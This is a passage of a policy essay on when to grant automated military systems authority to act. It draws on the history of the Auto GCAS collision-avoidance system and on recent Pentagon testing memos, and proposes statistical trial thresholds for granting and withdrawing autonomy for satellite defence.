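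To avoid nuisance activations, the designers measured how close to a crash pilots would willingly fly. Test pilots who dived at the ground from many angles didn't want to come within about 1.5 seconds of impact. The system therefore waits until only 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of reaction time remain, when a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done so. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that test pilots' trust depended partly on whether the system avoided nuisance activations and partly on whether it flew the recovery as they would have.

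The Air Force began installing Auto GCAS in F-16s in September 2014. The system saved its first pilot that November. The same month, another F-16 pilot became disoriented and crashed into the Gulf of Mexico. In *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Kamlet, 2016), NASA's Mark Skoog, who had worked on the system for years, describes "a complete reversal in pilot opinion" within weeks.

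*Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pages are undated, so the real total may be higher. The system has been in service on the F-35 since 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

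Over-cautious leaders were only partly to blame for the twenty years between the first working version and the first life saved. Older F-16s had analogue flight computers with no software to modify. The leaders who halted the programme also thought the data supported them, but they did not check what the data left out. Leaders would repeat this mistake if they counted a satellite program's false alarms without counting the approaches it correctly ignored.

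### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Auto GCAS is much better evidence for automatic dodging than for automatic shooting. Engineers have a map of the ground, and unlike an enemy, the ground doesn't disguise itself or change its behaviour to fool a computer. Almost no pilot wants to hit it, so the system doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions. If the system activates by mistake, the pilot usually loses a few seconds of flying, whereas a weapon that fires by mistake may kill someone or provoke a government.

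A mistaken recovery isn't always harmless. Nayak and colleagues point out that it could be disastrous for a display team flying in tight formation. The fielded system has an override.

Space systems also provide less feedback than fighters did. Fighters crashed often enough for the Air Force to know the losses that delay caused, and each rescue left recordings that engineers could examine. Nobody can count the satellites lost because a commander withheld authority. If an automatic weapon shot down a spacecraft, investigators might never learn whether the spacecraft had been hostile.

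Waiting until the last moment doesn't work well for satellites, even when they only need to dodge. An F-16 can get out of danger in under a second, but a satellite with weak thrusters may need hours. It has to act while a harmless approach and a hostile one still look alike, so some unnecessary dodges are unavoidable.

Engineers have begun to extend automatic protection against terrain to cover threats as well. According to Defense One (2026), the AI on an experimental X-62A jet evaded a simulated surface-to-air missile late in 2025 without any action by the pilot. This is closer to the warning satellite's problem than avoiding terrain is, but the missile was simulated, and the jet only had to evade it.

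### Pressure to field too soon

Leaders can also show too little caution, as the Army did when it trained Patriot crews to trust their system and fire early. Much of the pressure in the Pentagon now favours speed.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reducing its staff from 94 to 46 and ending its contractor support. Congress had created the office in 1983 to judge whether weapons work in realistic conditions, independently of the services that buy them. In his memo, Hegseth described some of the office's functions as redundant. The Pentagon expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

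An armed service that has promised a weapon by a certain date has a reason to accept weak evidence, as does the company that built it. The independent office has less at stake. Its review can still add delay without finding anything, since the services also run their own tests. But cutting the office's staff may not even speed up delegation, because a commander with less trustworthy evidence has a better reason to refuse it.

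Some newer rules treat delay as a risk. A memo on drone defences that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 tells commanders to weigh the dangers of both waiting and using the equipment, according to ExecutiveGov. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If testing points to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant interim approval while the paperwork continues. Legal reviews of weapons should take no more than ten days once lawyers have the information they need.

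Making officials explain a refusal is a good remedy for over-caution because it reveals the hidden harm of delay. But if only refusals require a signed explanation, a busy official has a reason to approve. The memo suits drone defence better than it would suit space, because drones attack often enough to show the harm of delay and to expose a bad system soon. It also keeps some safeguards, since it doesn't change the rules for using the equipment and counts a system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely.

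Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, has a similar strength and weakness. It should lead to a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. In a letter about the project, reported by MeriTalk in October 2026, two officials wrote that "evidence will decide outcomes." They want competitions, exercises and combat to determine which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. That may be the best test for cheap drones, but an interceptor in orbit might first be used in combat during a nuclear attack, when a poor result would come too late to be useful.

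Colonel Tim Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighters and uncrewed combat aircraft, described a middle course on the same panel as Pallone. He didn't want the pursuit of perfection to paralyse his programme. His team ran the software thousands of times in simulation, then checked that it behaved the same way in flight, and planned larger exercises for later. His one fixed limit was that a human would decide whether to use lethal force.

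### Deciding in advance what would change the answer

Commanders can guard against both kinds of error by writing down, before the trials, which results will expand a machine's authority and which will withdraw it. This prevents a nervous leader from raising the standard after every success, or a hurried one from lowering it when a deadline approaches. The controllers of Orbital Express removed approval steps in stages, and a written plan would set such stages in advance.

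The first stage can be limited enough to avoid the evidence circle. Suppose the warning satellite may dodge by itself only when its link is down and it would otherwise not respond at all. By the earlier expected-loss rule, a program that detects only half of all attacks is still worth using in quiet times, provided it flags fewer than 1 in 200 harmless approaches. Detecting five out of five staged attacks would be enough to show that it probably detects more than half, since a program that detected exactly half would pass only 3 percent of the time. At ten live trials a year, that takes six months. Shadow mode can supply the 600 or so harmless approaches needed to check the false-alarm rate, in about six weeks if a hundred satellites each have one such approach a week.

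The staged attacks must resemble real ones, and five tests can't cover many kinds of attack. The permission should therefore come with a fuel limit and an expiry date. Before widening the permission, the commander could require the software to detect 59 staged attacks without a miss, the number needed to show a detection rate above 95 percent. That would take one satellite six years, but several satellites with the same software could divide the tests among them.

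The rule for withdrawing authority needs as much thought. Many leaders would suspend the program after one false alarm. If its true false-alarm rate were 1 in 1,000 approaches, five times better than required, that rule would still have a 45 percent chance of suspending it within 600 approaches. Waiting for three false alarms would reduce that chance to about 2 percent, and would still suspend a program whose rate had risen to 1 in 100 about 94 percent of the time. A jammer can do more harm by mistake, so a commander might reasonably suspend it after the first false alarm and accept the interruptions.

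Some events, such as a major software change or the arrival of an unfamiliar kind of inspection satellite, should suspend the permission regardless of the count. Someone who neither built the program nor commands the satellite should do the counting. Once the evidence has been collected, a named officer should have a fixed time to grant or refuse permission, and should sign her reasons either way. She may still refuse for a reason outside the tests, such as delicate negotiations with the other satellite's owner, but that refusal should have an expiry date too.

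For destructive interception, the plan may have to state that no affordable set of trials would justify standing permission to fire in peacetime. Officials should put this in writing before a crisis, because during one somebody will argue that the weapon has never made a mistake, even though it has had no opportunity to make one.
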